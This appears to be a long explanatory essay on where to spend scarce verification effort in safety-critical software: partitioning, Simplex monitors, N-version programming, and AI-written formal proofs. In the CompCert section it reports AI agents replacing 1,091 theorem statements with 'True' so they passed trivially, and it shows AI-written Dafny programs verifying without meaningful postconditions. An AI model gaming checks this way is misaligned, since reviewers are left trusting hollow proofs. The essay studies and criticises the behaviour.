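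If attacks took so little effort that someone could try every component, the defender should minimize the sum of expected losses, rather than the largest expected loss, which is what matters when an attacker chooses one target. In the three-component example, the defender would return to the original expected-loss plan and restore the two hours withdrawn from C.

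## The case for redesigning the system so that less needs checking

Designers can reduce the need for checking by changing a system so that fewer of its components can do serious harm. The trusted core is the set of components that must be correct for a safety or security property to hold. Components outside it need less checking. Supporters of redesign argue that a small checking budget does the most good when the trusted core is small enough to check thoroughly.

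In the hypothetical software company, the compression library can alter all three products because it runs inside the build tool. The company could run the library as a separate program that can only receive a file and return a compressed one. The build tool would decompress the result with the same small decompressor that customers use, and compare it with the original. A tampered library could still delay an update, but the comparison would fail if the library added a back door. The company would have to check the decompressor, the comparison and whatever keeps the library separate, but could leave the library mostly unchecked.

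### Partitioning

Partitioning is separation that stops a fault in one component from affecting another. Suppose an aircraft computer runs both a level A flight-control program and a level D maintenance log. If a fault in the log could overwrite the control program's data, the log would need level A checks too. A partitioning kernel prevents this in three steps:

1. It gives each program its own region of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside that region.
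2. It runs the programs on a fixed timetable, for example 15 milliseconds of flight control and then 5 of logging. A log that gets stuck in a loop uses up only its own time.
3. It lets programs exchange data only through channels that the designers have declared, so that the receiving program can check each message.

The log can then stay at level D, but the kernel joins the trusted core and must meet level A. Partitioning also leaves fewer interactions to check. If engineers could divide the Camry's source files into ten equal partitions, only about 154,000 of the 1.5 million pairs of files would share a partition. Engineers would still have to check the declared channels between partitions, because a partition does not stop a program from sending a plausible but wrong number.

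Separation in time is harder on processors with several cores, because programs on different cores compete for shared hardware such as memory. LDRA says that partitioning deals with many of the most significant sources of interference but not all, and that developers must test whether it works. They do this by running programs designed to overload the shared hardware and measuring how much the critical program slows down.

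### A checked monitor over an unchecked controller

Partitioning does not help when the complex component is the one in control. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains another approach with the example of sorting a list. A fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough to prove correct. A small verified program allows the fast one only to rearrange the items, not to change, add or delete any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead, so the final list is correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

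A flight controller is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's answer is to check only whether the aircraft would remain in a state from which a simpler controller could recover. This is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, describe as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. It works as follows:

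1. Engineers build a simple, reliable controller and work out its recovery region, the set of states from which it can bring the system back to normal.
2. In normal operation, a complex controller proposes each command.
3. A monitor calculates the state that the command would lead to.
4. If that state is inside the recovery region, the system carries out the command. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it and the simple controller takes over.

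The recovery region must be smaller than the set of safe states. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 20 metres a second and the simple controller can slow it by 5 metres a second every second. The drone needs 40 metres to stop, so a monitor that waited until it was 10 metres away would act too late. At 30 metres a second, the drone would need 90 metres. For systems with many variables, engineers look for a region that the system will never leave while the simple controller is running. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides by Foo on Sha's earlier work, describes a method for finding the largest such region of a particular shape.

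Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can stabilise. Sha also describes a flight-guidance system, too complex to certify above level C, that sends steering commands to a level A autopilot.

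For the design to be safe, engineers must verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one or the switching software, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the other faults. Partitioning can provide much of the first two guarantees.

### What the redesign saves

Suppose a 100,000-line controller could cause a catastrophe. The developers can bring all of it up to level A, or they can add 5,000 lines of monitor, switch and simple controller at level A and develop the original 100,000 lines to level C. On the Eurocontrol estimates, the costs in person-years are:

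| Lines per day at levels A and C | All 100,000 lines at level A | 5,000 lines at A, 100,000 at C | Saving before the cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 15 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| 7.5 and 27.5 (middle of each range) | 61 | 20 | 41 |
| 3 and 40 | 152 | 19 | 133 |

The redesign reduces total effort only if it saves more work than it takes to prove that the 100,000 lines cannot interfere with the 5,000. In the middle case, a proof as large as seL4's, which took about 20 person-years, would still leave a saving of about 20 person-years. In the least favourable case, such a proof would take over three times the effort that the redesign saves. A company can reduce this effort by using the same partitioning kernel in several products, but must still show that each product configures it correctly. The company must also analyse the recovery region, and the figures leave out that work.

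### Failures that a monitor cannot detect

Unlike the check on the sorted list, a stability check doesn't cover everything that matters about the result. For example, a guidance system can steer an aircraft towards the wrong airport without ever leaving the recovery region. A monitor also misses hazards that its designers did not think of, and it can fail in the same way as the controller if both rely on the same faulty sensor.

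These gaps can matter more than faults in the monitor's code. Suppose the complex controller issues a dangerous command on 1 flight in 1,000, the monitor's rules cover 99% of such commands, and the monitor itself independently malfunctions on 1 flight in 10,000. The chance that a dangerous command gets through is about

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.0001) = 0.0000101

or roughly 1 in 100,000 flights. Making the monitor's code perfect would lower this by only 1%. Extending its rules to cover 99.9% of dangerous commands would lower it by nearly 90%. Once the monitor is fairly reliable, the team should therefore spend its next hours looking for missing hazards.

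Stricter rules can also make the system perform worse. A monitor that rejects too many harmless commands will keep switching to the simple controller, which may fly less efficiently or be unable to finish the mission.

### Splitting a strict requirement

If a catastrophe requires two components to fail together, safety standards may allow less checking of each. Sorokos (2017), in *Generation of Model-Based Safety Arguments from Automatically Allocated Safety Integrity Levels*, explains the rule in ARP4754A, an earlier edition of the guidance on developing whole aircraft systems. Engineers first list the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the dangerous event. For each combination, they can then choose between two options:

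- One component keeps the full level, and the others may be up to two levels lower.
- Two components may each be one level lower, and any others up to two levels lower.

If a catastrophic event requires two failures, one component may be at level A and the other at level C, or both may be at level B. A component that can cause the event alone must stay at level A. This normally includes the voter or switch that chooses between two channels, because a fault in it can defeat both channels.

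ISO 26262 has a similar rule for cars, called decomposition. If QM counts as 0 and grades A to D as 1 to 4, the grades of the two parts must add up to the original grade. Developers can therefore split a grade D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. They must show that the parts are sufficiently independent, and must still test the combined system to grade D.

Splitting does not save effort if both components are equally long. At the middle of the Eurocontrol ranges, one 10,000-line program takes about 6.1 person-years at level A. Two programs of that length take 6.5 person-years in total if both are at level B, or 7.7 if one is at A and the other at C. The monitor example saves effort because the strictly checked part is 20 times shorter than the rest.

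Splitting a fixed budget among several versions of a program also leaves less checking for each. In Foo's model, a program that receives effort E works with probability e^(−1/E). With E = 10, a single program fails 9.5% of the time. If three teams share the same effort, each version fails 26% of the time and a majority fails 17% of the time, even if the failures are independent. With E = 100, however, the single program fails 1.0% of the time and the majority only 0.26%. Foo's conclusion that a single version nearly always does better holds in this model only if that version would fail more than about 4.4% of the time. Critical software should fail far less often than that, so the case for redundancy depends mainly on whether the failures are independent.

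### Whether separate versions fail independently

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. Without independence, the chance is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If one in ten of the first channel's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often. This can happen even if the teams that build them never communicate. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each channel fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 uses, but both fail together once in 10,000.

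*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes Knight and Leveson's 27-version experiment, published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote the programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students received 15 worked examples and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

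Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs from each run with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected from their individual failure rates.

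Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults.

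Redundancy still reduced failures about 18-fold. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three combined by majority vote. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million.

### The dispute over the experiment

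The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. A UCLA study of six programs in six languages found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

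Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They thought the specification for the six-language study, which was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, left less room for diversity than their own short specification.

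The critics' strongest evidence is a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, although the programmers had used a method close to UCLA's. Voting among three programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. The critics were right that one student exercise could not settle the technique's value, but Knight and Leveson had not claimed that it did. They said their result applied to one program and that engineers should not assume independence when calculating reliability. They also noted that almost no experiment had compared extra versions with spending the same money on better testing or formal proof.

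With AI, it has since become much less work to produce extra versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and programs written by AI coding agents. Of the programs produced by 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| Result per million test inputs | Human programmers | AI coding agents |
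|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Coincident failures expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs had fewer coincident failures, yet voting reduced their average failures only about threefold. Both can be true because a coincident failure can involve two programs or many. Voting failed so often that a large share of the 48 programs must have failed together on many of the 429 inputs. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures, but any group with two faultless programs never fails, even when the third program does.

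Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered free of such problems. If Ron and colleagues are right, clarifying those parts might do more good than writing another version of the program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs written by twelve AI models for 224 short programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all three came from the same model. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the instructions.

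A monitor has a simpler task than a second version of the controller. It might only check whether the drone can still stop in time, so its programmers have fewer opportunities to make the controller's mistakes. But designers can't assume that its failures are independent of the controller's either, especially if both use the same sensors or the same mistaken requirement.

### Monitors around machine-learned components in aircraft

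Monitors are attractive for machine learning because the usual checks do not fit it well. DO-178C calls for developers to trace code to requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, which nobody can trace individually to requirements.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes run-time assurance as an alternative to showing before use that a complex function is safe. In this design, which is close to Simplex, a safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the monitor detects unsafe behaviour, it disengages the function and starts a recovery function. According to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269*, the components that provide this protection must meet the level set by the safety assessment. The standard's examples include a machine-learned autopilot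 and a system that prevents collisions with the ground.

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a slide deck from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, claims that a learned component backed by a monitor and a recovery function may behave unexpectedly without affecting safety. This is true only if the monitor can recognise the hazard in time and the recovery function can then save the aircraft. The method suits ground collision because the danger is easy to define and pulling up is usually a safe response. A learned system that looks for other aircraft in camera images is harder to monitor, since a simple monitor using the same camera may not detect that the system has missed one.

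European guidance on the learned components themselves is still developing. EASA invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, which it planned to consolidate afterwards. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and a version of the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

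## The case that AI will make complete checking affordable

Redesigning a system reduces the amount of code that needs a proof. If proofs took little enough effort, nobody would have to choose which code to prove. Some computer scientists expect this to happen within a few years, because AI systems can now write formal proofs and a much smaller program can check them.

Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, estimates that proving the seL4 kernel correct took half a person-day of work per line of code. At that rate, he argues, the bugs in most systems cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He expects AI to change this by writing proofs without expert guidance. He also thinks AI makes proofs more necessary, since he would rather have a proof of AI-written code than ask people to review it. The speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* uses "vericoding" to describe a process in which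 a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and its proof.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) proposes rebuilding cryptographic libraries, databases and compilers in this way. He created Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs, so he has an interest in the outcome. He argues that engineers could safely combine components proved correct against shared specifications. That would address a concern raised by Brugger and colleagues, who found that proving only the critical components correct generally gives no strong guarantee about the whole system.

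### Why the checker does not have to trust the prover

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the factors came from a lucky guess. Formal proofs have the same property, because a proof checker tests every step against a fixed set of rules. If an AI model writes a step that doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

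The AI model therefore stays outside the trusted core. De Moura says the part of Lean that must be correct is a proof checker of a few thousand lines. Programmers have written several independent versions of it in different languages. A disagreement between two versions can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone, according to slides from Lean (2026).

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written, so someone still has to judge whether it is the right theorem. Kleppmann accepts this but expects writing a specification to be far quicker than writing a proof by hand. For some components, de Moura suggests the shortcut of writing a slow program that is obviously correct, using it as the specification, and having the AI prove that a fast program always gives the same results.

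### What AI has proved so far

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. His colleague Kim Morrison had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rewrite it in Lean with little guidance. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original data. But a compressor that never made anything smaller would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles files that the compressor did not produce, such as one an attacker has crafted.

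In February 2026, de Moura wrote that AI could not yet prove a C compiler correct. Later that year, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a large step in that direction. CompCert is a C compiler that already had a machine-checked proof in the language Rocq. One researcher directed AI agents that translated the compiler and its proof into another language, Lean, in about six weeks. The main theorem is that a compiled program does only what the original C program permits, if the original is free of certain errors. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Of the researcher's 1,071 messages to them, only three gave technical direction.

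The agents' logs record 83.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. That many tokens would cost about $74,000 at the GPT-5.5 prices of June 2026. The true figure may differ, since the agents ran on newer models and some sessions are missing from the logs. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, but these figures don't show what a new proof of that size would cost, because the agents had the old proof to follow.

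A follow-up experiment did require new proofs. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the Lean compiler produce faster programs. Without human help, the model added three optimisations and proved that the compiler was still correct. By comparison, repairing the proofs for one new feature in seL4 took about a person-year. Two other AI models given the same task added no newly proved optimisations. Each model had only one attempt, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably any of them could repeat its result.

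Other results from 2026 vary widely. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that using AI to prove seL4's roughly 70,000 proof goals would cost about $0.9 million, or roughly $43,000 for each of the 20.5 person-years that the original proof took. The estimate assumes that an AI could prove every goal at the average price of a benchmark problem. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), AI models wrote the annotations that the VeriFast verifier needs to check a function, and only 31.4% of the functions passed. *Specula* (2026) reports much lower costs for model checking, with a median of $57 per system across 48 systems, but model checking gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the code.

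### Measuring the burden of proof

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different tasks and use different units. Some proof engineers want researchers to report a standard ratio instead, the verification burden:

verification burden = cost of proving the program correct / cost of writing it

To measure the ratio of proving effort to writing effort, a researcher gives an AI agent a specification and counts the tokens it uses to write a program that passes basic tests. The same model then tries to prove the program correct, and the researcher counts those tokens, including failed attempts. If writing takes 100 tokens and proving takes 1,000, the ratio is 10. Tokens from a single model are easier to compare than person-years, which depend heavily on who does the work. Researchers also need to report how much the ratio varies between tasks, since a few difficult proofs can dominate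 the average.

The burden, or the ratio of proof effort to coding effort, determines how much a team must ration verification. A team that can spend as many tokens on proofs as on writing code could prove about a tenth of its code at a burden of 10, and all of it at a burden of 1. For seL4, measured in person-years, the burden was about 9, or 5 excluding the work on reusable tools and libraries.

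Few AI studies report how much formal verification adds to the cost of software work, but *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, gives some idea. Agents read about 200,000 tokens per attempt in an unaided baseline and 438,000 when they had to do the formal work from start to finish, so the formal work added about 1.2 times the baseline amount. The number of tokens per successful proof would be higher, since these figures are per attempt.

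The ratio doesn't include the work of writing and checking the specification. A burden of 1 would mean that proofs are practical for code that already has a good specification.

### Proofs that establish almost nothing

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, a programmer could write:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
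  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The line beginning with "ensures" is a postcondition, which must hold whenever the method finishes. The verifier accepts this program because 0 is not negative, but the program returns 0 even for the list 5, 3, 7. A proper specification would require the returned number to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger.

A specification can also fail to constrain a system because the situation it describes never arises. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a grant must eventually follow every request. A system in which nobody can send a request satisfies the rule vacuously. Software can detect this particular problem by replacing "a grant follows" with a condition that is always false and rerunning the verifier. If the system still passes, no request ever occurs.

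In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written programs pass verification without a meaningful specification. They reproduced an earlier method in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny, revises it until the verifier accepts it, and translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each problem in three collections of short programming tasks.

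| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Share that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, the verifier had no postcondition to prove, though it still checked other properties, such as whether the program would eventually stop. On HumanEval, only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed them.

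The prompt probably explains much of this, because it contained an example without a postcondition and the model followed that example. The last row of the table also understates how many programs had useful specifications. It excludes good postconditions written directly in the method, because they don't refer to a separate specification, but it would include a reference to a specification that is always true. The result is therefore good evidence against measuring quality by the verifier's acceptance rate, but it does not show that AI models can't write specifications.

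Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. It produced fully verified Rust programs in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one collection of problems and 1,545 of 6,870 on another. Hidden tests then found failures in 11.5% of the verified programs in the first collection and 14.8% in the second. Possible causes include a weak specification, a mistake in the translation to Rust, or a mistake in the tests themselves.

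To test the specifications more directly, a separate check turns each postcondition into a program and tests whether that program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. In the second collection, 1,316 verified programs had passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed this check and the others that the benchmark requires. Many programs that passed the hidden tests therefore had specifications that did not fully capture the task.

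The same problem arose in the CompCert project, where AI agents first translating the compiler's theorems replaced 1,091 of the statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The translated files still compiled, but other agents found the replacements by comparing the translation with the original before the main proof work began. Reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and statements used about 59% of the project's tokens, compared with 27% for rebuilding the proofs. Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped reviewing earlier, since the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven rounds.

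Two errors got past all the reviews and were found only during the proof work. In one case, a theorem was false because it lacked two necessary assumptions, and the agents found a counterexample while trying to prove it. Proof attempts are good at exposing specifications that require too much, but an error is more likely to go unnoticed when the specification requires too little, because that makes the proof easier.

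### Who checks the translation

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a similar project in economics and computer science. AI agents translated 20 research papers completely into Lean, and four more in part, producing 986,391 lines that compile. At standard prices, the tokens for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000. The work also uncovered small errors and unstated assumptions in published papers.

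Nobody has to read most of those lines. For each paper, the agents collect the definitions and main theorems in a short file, and a person needs to compare only that file with the paper. But Garg writes that people have "only sparsely" made this comparison, although he built a dashboard for it. Most of the intended users cannot read Lean well enough. Garg, who has not written any of the Lean code, says he cannot easily tell whether the definition of one standard algorithm is right.

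The short file can also depend on definitions elsewhere. One theorem states that a certain error is convex, a property of the shape of a curve. A reader who accepts that theorem also relies on the library's definition of "convex", which perhaps nobody has checked.

In the meantime, AI models do the comparison. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another judges whether the result matches the original. This is better than asking the model that wrote the statement whether it is right, but Garg acknowledges that the models may all make the same mistakes. A separate project with the same name has human experts write the main definitions, which makes its library more trustworthy but slower to build.

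### An economic model in which checking stays scarce

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that verification will become the main limit on what people gain from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which are limited. The gap between the two costs determines how much AI-produced work people can afford to check.

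From these assumptions, Catalini and colleagues derive that the gap widens and that the amount of work people can verify limits the value of AI's output. Queues of AI-written code waiting for human review would be an early symptom. Catalini and colleagues also derive that firms will find it profitable to use unverified work, because other people bear part of the risk.

The widening gap follows almost directly from the assumption that verification depends on human time. Suppose a firm's experts have 200 hours a week and need two hours to check a component. If AI writes 1,000 components a week, they can check 100 of them, or a tenth. If machine-checked proofs leave the experts with only the specification to read, which takes 12 minutes per component, they can check all 1,000. But if output then rises to 10,000, they can again check only a tenth.

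The gap doesn't have to reopen if one specification covers many versions of a program. GPT-6 Astra changed more than 2,800 lines of the compiler and its proofs, but the main theorem stayed the same, so nobody had to decide again what a correct compiler should do. Catalini and colleagues' model fits best where each new piece of work needs its own judgement about what counts as correct.

Catalini and colleagues also treat expert verifiers as a scarce resource that firms must allocate. They expect the shortage to get worse because AI is taking over the junior work through which people become experts. This prediction could fail if firms find other ways to train people.

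Critics call AI-led verification an illusion, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Whether they are right depends on how often their errors coincide, which researchers have to measure. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the errors of AI-written programs were far from independent, which supports the concern. But the objection applies to AI models that judge specifications or translations, as in EconCSLib, and not to a proof checker, which follows fixed rules.

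Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that AI has made plausible scientific papers easy to produce, but every reader who wants to check one must reconstruct its reasoning. Ma doubts that better AI will solve this by itself, partly because people can keep submitting work from less reliable systems. Formal proofs avoid much of the problem because any reader can rerun the checker and reject an invalid proof, whoever produced it. But every reader still has to understand the theorem or trust someone who does.

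### Which costs fall and which remain

In interviews by Brugger and colleagues, practitioners gave several reasons for limiting their use of proof. Most cited the criticality of the software, and ten of the 29 cited the balance of costs and benefits, with one calling proof "ridiculously expensive". Cheaper AI-written proofs would weaken both reasons. Four said that proof suits code that seldom changes, but the compiler experiment suggests that AI can also reduce the cost of updating proofs, at least when the main theorem stays the same.

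Even if proofs took little effort to produce, they would still require well-defined requirements, a need that some of the practitioners also stressed. Most of the interviewees were researchers, and more than half had helped develop the tools they used, so other engineers may see even more obstacles.

Proofs also depend on things they don't cover. Wang and colleagues still compared their compiler with the original on more than 18,000 programs, partly because the theorem doesn't show that the translation is faithful. The proof also doesn't cover the parser, assembler or linker. If Rushby was right that commercial avionics incidents came from wrong requirements, the work left after a proof includes finding the mistakes that have mattered most in aviation.

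If AI greatly reduces the effort of writing proofs, the time needed to write and check a specification will matter much more in deciding which components to prove first. Take a hypothetical file compressor and guidance system of 1,000 lines each. At Kleppmann's figure of half a day per line, proving either one takes 500 person-days. Experts need two days to specify the compressor but 50 to specify the guidance system, because people disagree about what it should do in unusual situations. If AI cut the proof effort a hundredfold, each proof would take five person-days, while specifying the guidance system would still take 50 days.

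| Component | Days to specify | Total days with human-written proof | Total days with AI-written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| File compressor | 2 | 502 | 7 |
| Guidance system | 50 | 550 | 55 |

With human-written proofs, the two components take nearly the same amount of work, so the team should start with the one that carries more risk. With AI-written proofs, the guidance system takes about eight times as much work as the compressor. If proving the guidance system would prevent five times as much expected loss as proving the compressor, it would be the better choice with human-written proofs, but the compressor would give more benefit per day of work with AI-written ones. The team could prove the compressor in about a week and then turn to the guidance system, whose specification would still need 50 days of expert work.

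## Does stricter checking produce fewer failures?

DO-178C and similar standards require more work at stricter criticality levels, on the assumption that fewer dangerous faults will remain. Unlike a machine-checked proof, meeting these requirements does not establish a definite statement about a component. If the extra work removes few faults, a team would do better to spend those hours elsewhere. The evidence is limited, partly because companies rarely publish their fault densities (the number of faults per thousand lines of code). Thomas (2021) regretted how little data exists on fault density in delivered software.

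### The C-130J dispute

Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ challenged the assumption in a 2003 article for the defence software journal CrossTalk. He described static analysis of military aircraft programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines, ranging from flight control to anti-skid brakes. The analysts found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of level A and level B code, though German published no counts by level. DO-178B, the edition then in force, required MC/DC only at level A. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

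Lloyd's Register examined about half of the software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, and a second company, Aerosystems, examined the rest. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), Dewi Daniels, who had led one of the Lloyd's Register analysis teams, objected that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts saw it. The analysts had also counted anomalies in about seven categories, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

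Daniels had personally analysed the worst program, which had 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the program. The certification representative rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement.

Daniels was recalling work from more than 20 years earlier, and his accounts vary slightly. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels (2014) said only that the analysis came before the end of testing "in many cases". When another engineer pressed him in 2019, he conceded that some of the software might have completed the process. Even if some of it had, the comparison provides little evidence about finished software.

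Suppose level A and level B code both start with 25 anomalies per thousand lines, and verification removes 90% of them at level A and 80% at level B. Verified code then has 2.5 anomalies per thousand lines at level A and 5 at level B. If analysts examine all the code when only a quarter of each level has been verified, they find 19.4 at level A and 20.0 at level B, a difference of about 3% rather than twofold.

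Counting every kind of anomaly together also hides differences in the number that affect safety. German reported that about 1% of anomalies had safety implications. If level A code had half as many of these anomalies as level B code and the same number of others, its total would be only 0.5% lower.

Programming language and supplier could also outweigh any effect of the level. German reported averages of 26 to 167 anomalies per thousand lines for C, 25 for Ada and 4 for SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed for rigorous analysis. Daniels accepted that ordering but noted that the SPARK figure came from a single program and that the best C program did better than the average Ada one.

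Even a sound comparison of levels A and B in DO-178C would test only a small increase in strictness. Level A adds just two objectives, MC/DC and the verification of machine code that nobody can trace to the source code, and requires an independent checker for more of the others. The comparison could not show whether either level is better than level D. Daniels's objections therefore remove a piece of evidence against strict levels, but they don't provide any evidence in favour of them.

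### What the static analysis cost

German's figures are more useful for estimating cost. On average, about 10% of a military aircraft's software, or roughly 500,000 lines, was safety-critical. After development, independent analysts examined this code for less than $13 million per aircraft type, or at most about $26 a line. That was less than 0.4% of the total development cost on average.

The midpoints of the Eurocontrol ranges are 7.5 lines a day at level A and 14 at level B. If we assume for illustration that a day's work costs $800, level A costs about $50 more per line than level B. Moving from B to A would then have to prevent nearly twice as much expected loss as static analysis to be equally good value. Nobody has published the fault counts needed to tell whether it does.

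The static analysis methods also differed in how much they found for their cost. Reading through the code found about 60% of all the anomalies. Semantic analysis, which works out mathematically what each path through a program computes, cost the most per anomaly found. German said that how to target such techniques was an important subject for research.

### Fault densities in delivered software

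Experts broadly agree on the fault density that good safety-critical software achieves. McDermid and Kelly, in *Software in Safety Critical Systems* (2006), described about one fault per thousand lines as world class and fewer than 0.1 as exceptional. Ladkin (2005) reports that he, McDermid, Thomas and Peter Amey agreed in 2004 that good practice delivered fewer than one defect per thousand lines. The two judgements are not independent, because McDermid took part in both, and neither source gives separate figures for each criticality level.

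*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) shows how much such figures depend on human review. Adelard, a safety consultancy, ran a static analyser on the input and output modules of a mature, widely used industrial control system. The tool reported 2,462 findings in 165,785 lines, or 14.85 per thousand. Analysts judged 95 of them significant, grouped these into 13 issues and kept eight. Stroud gives the final density as 0.07 per thousand lines, using a smaller total of 120,499 lines. Human review alone reduced the density by a factor of more than 200, so comparing levels using unreviewed counts could easily be meaningless.

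Six of the eight faults were race conditions, which cause errors only when two operations happen with unlucky timing. In one, the program copied a 32-bit clock in two halves, and if the clock advanced at the wrong moment between them, the program recorded a time about 65 seconds too late. Stroud calculated that this would happen about once in 20.8 years on a device reading the clock once a second, but every four months among 60 such devices. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reveal such a fault, however strict the coverage target.

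Stroud does not give the modules' safety integrity level and has no second system to compare them with. Years of use may also have exposed faults that the maintainers then repaired. A low defect density from static analysis also does not mean that the requirements were right, because such counts include only implementation bugs, as Bishop (2020) points out in *Request for links to papers about software defect densities*.

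### From fault counts to failure rates

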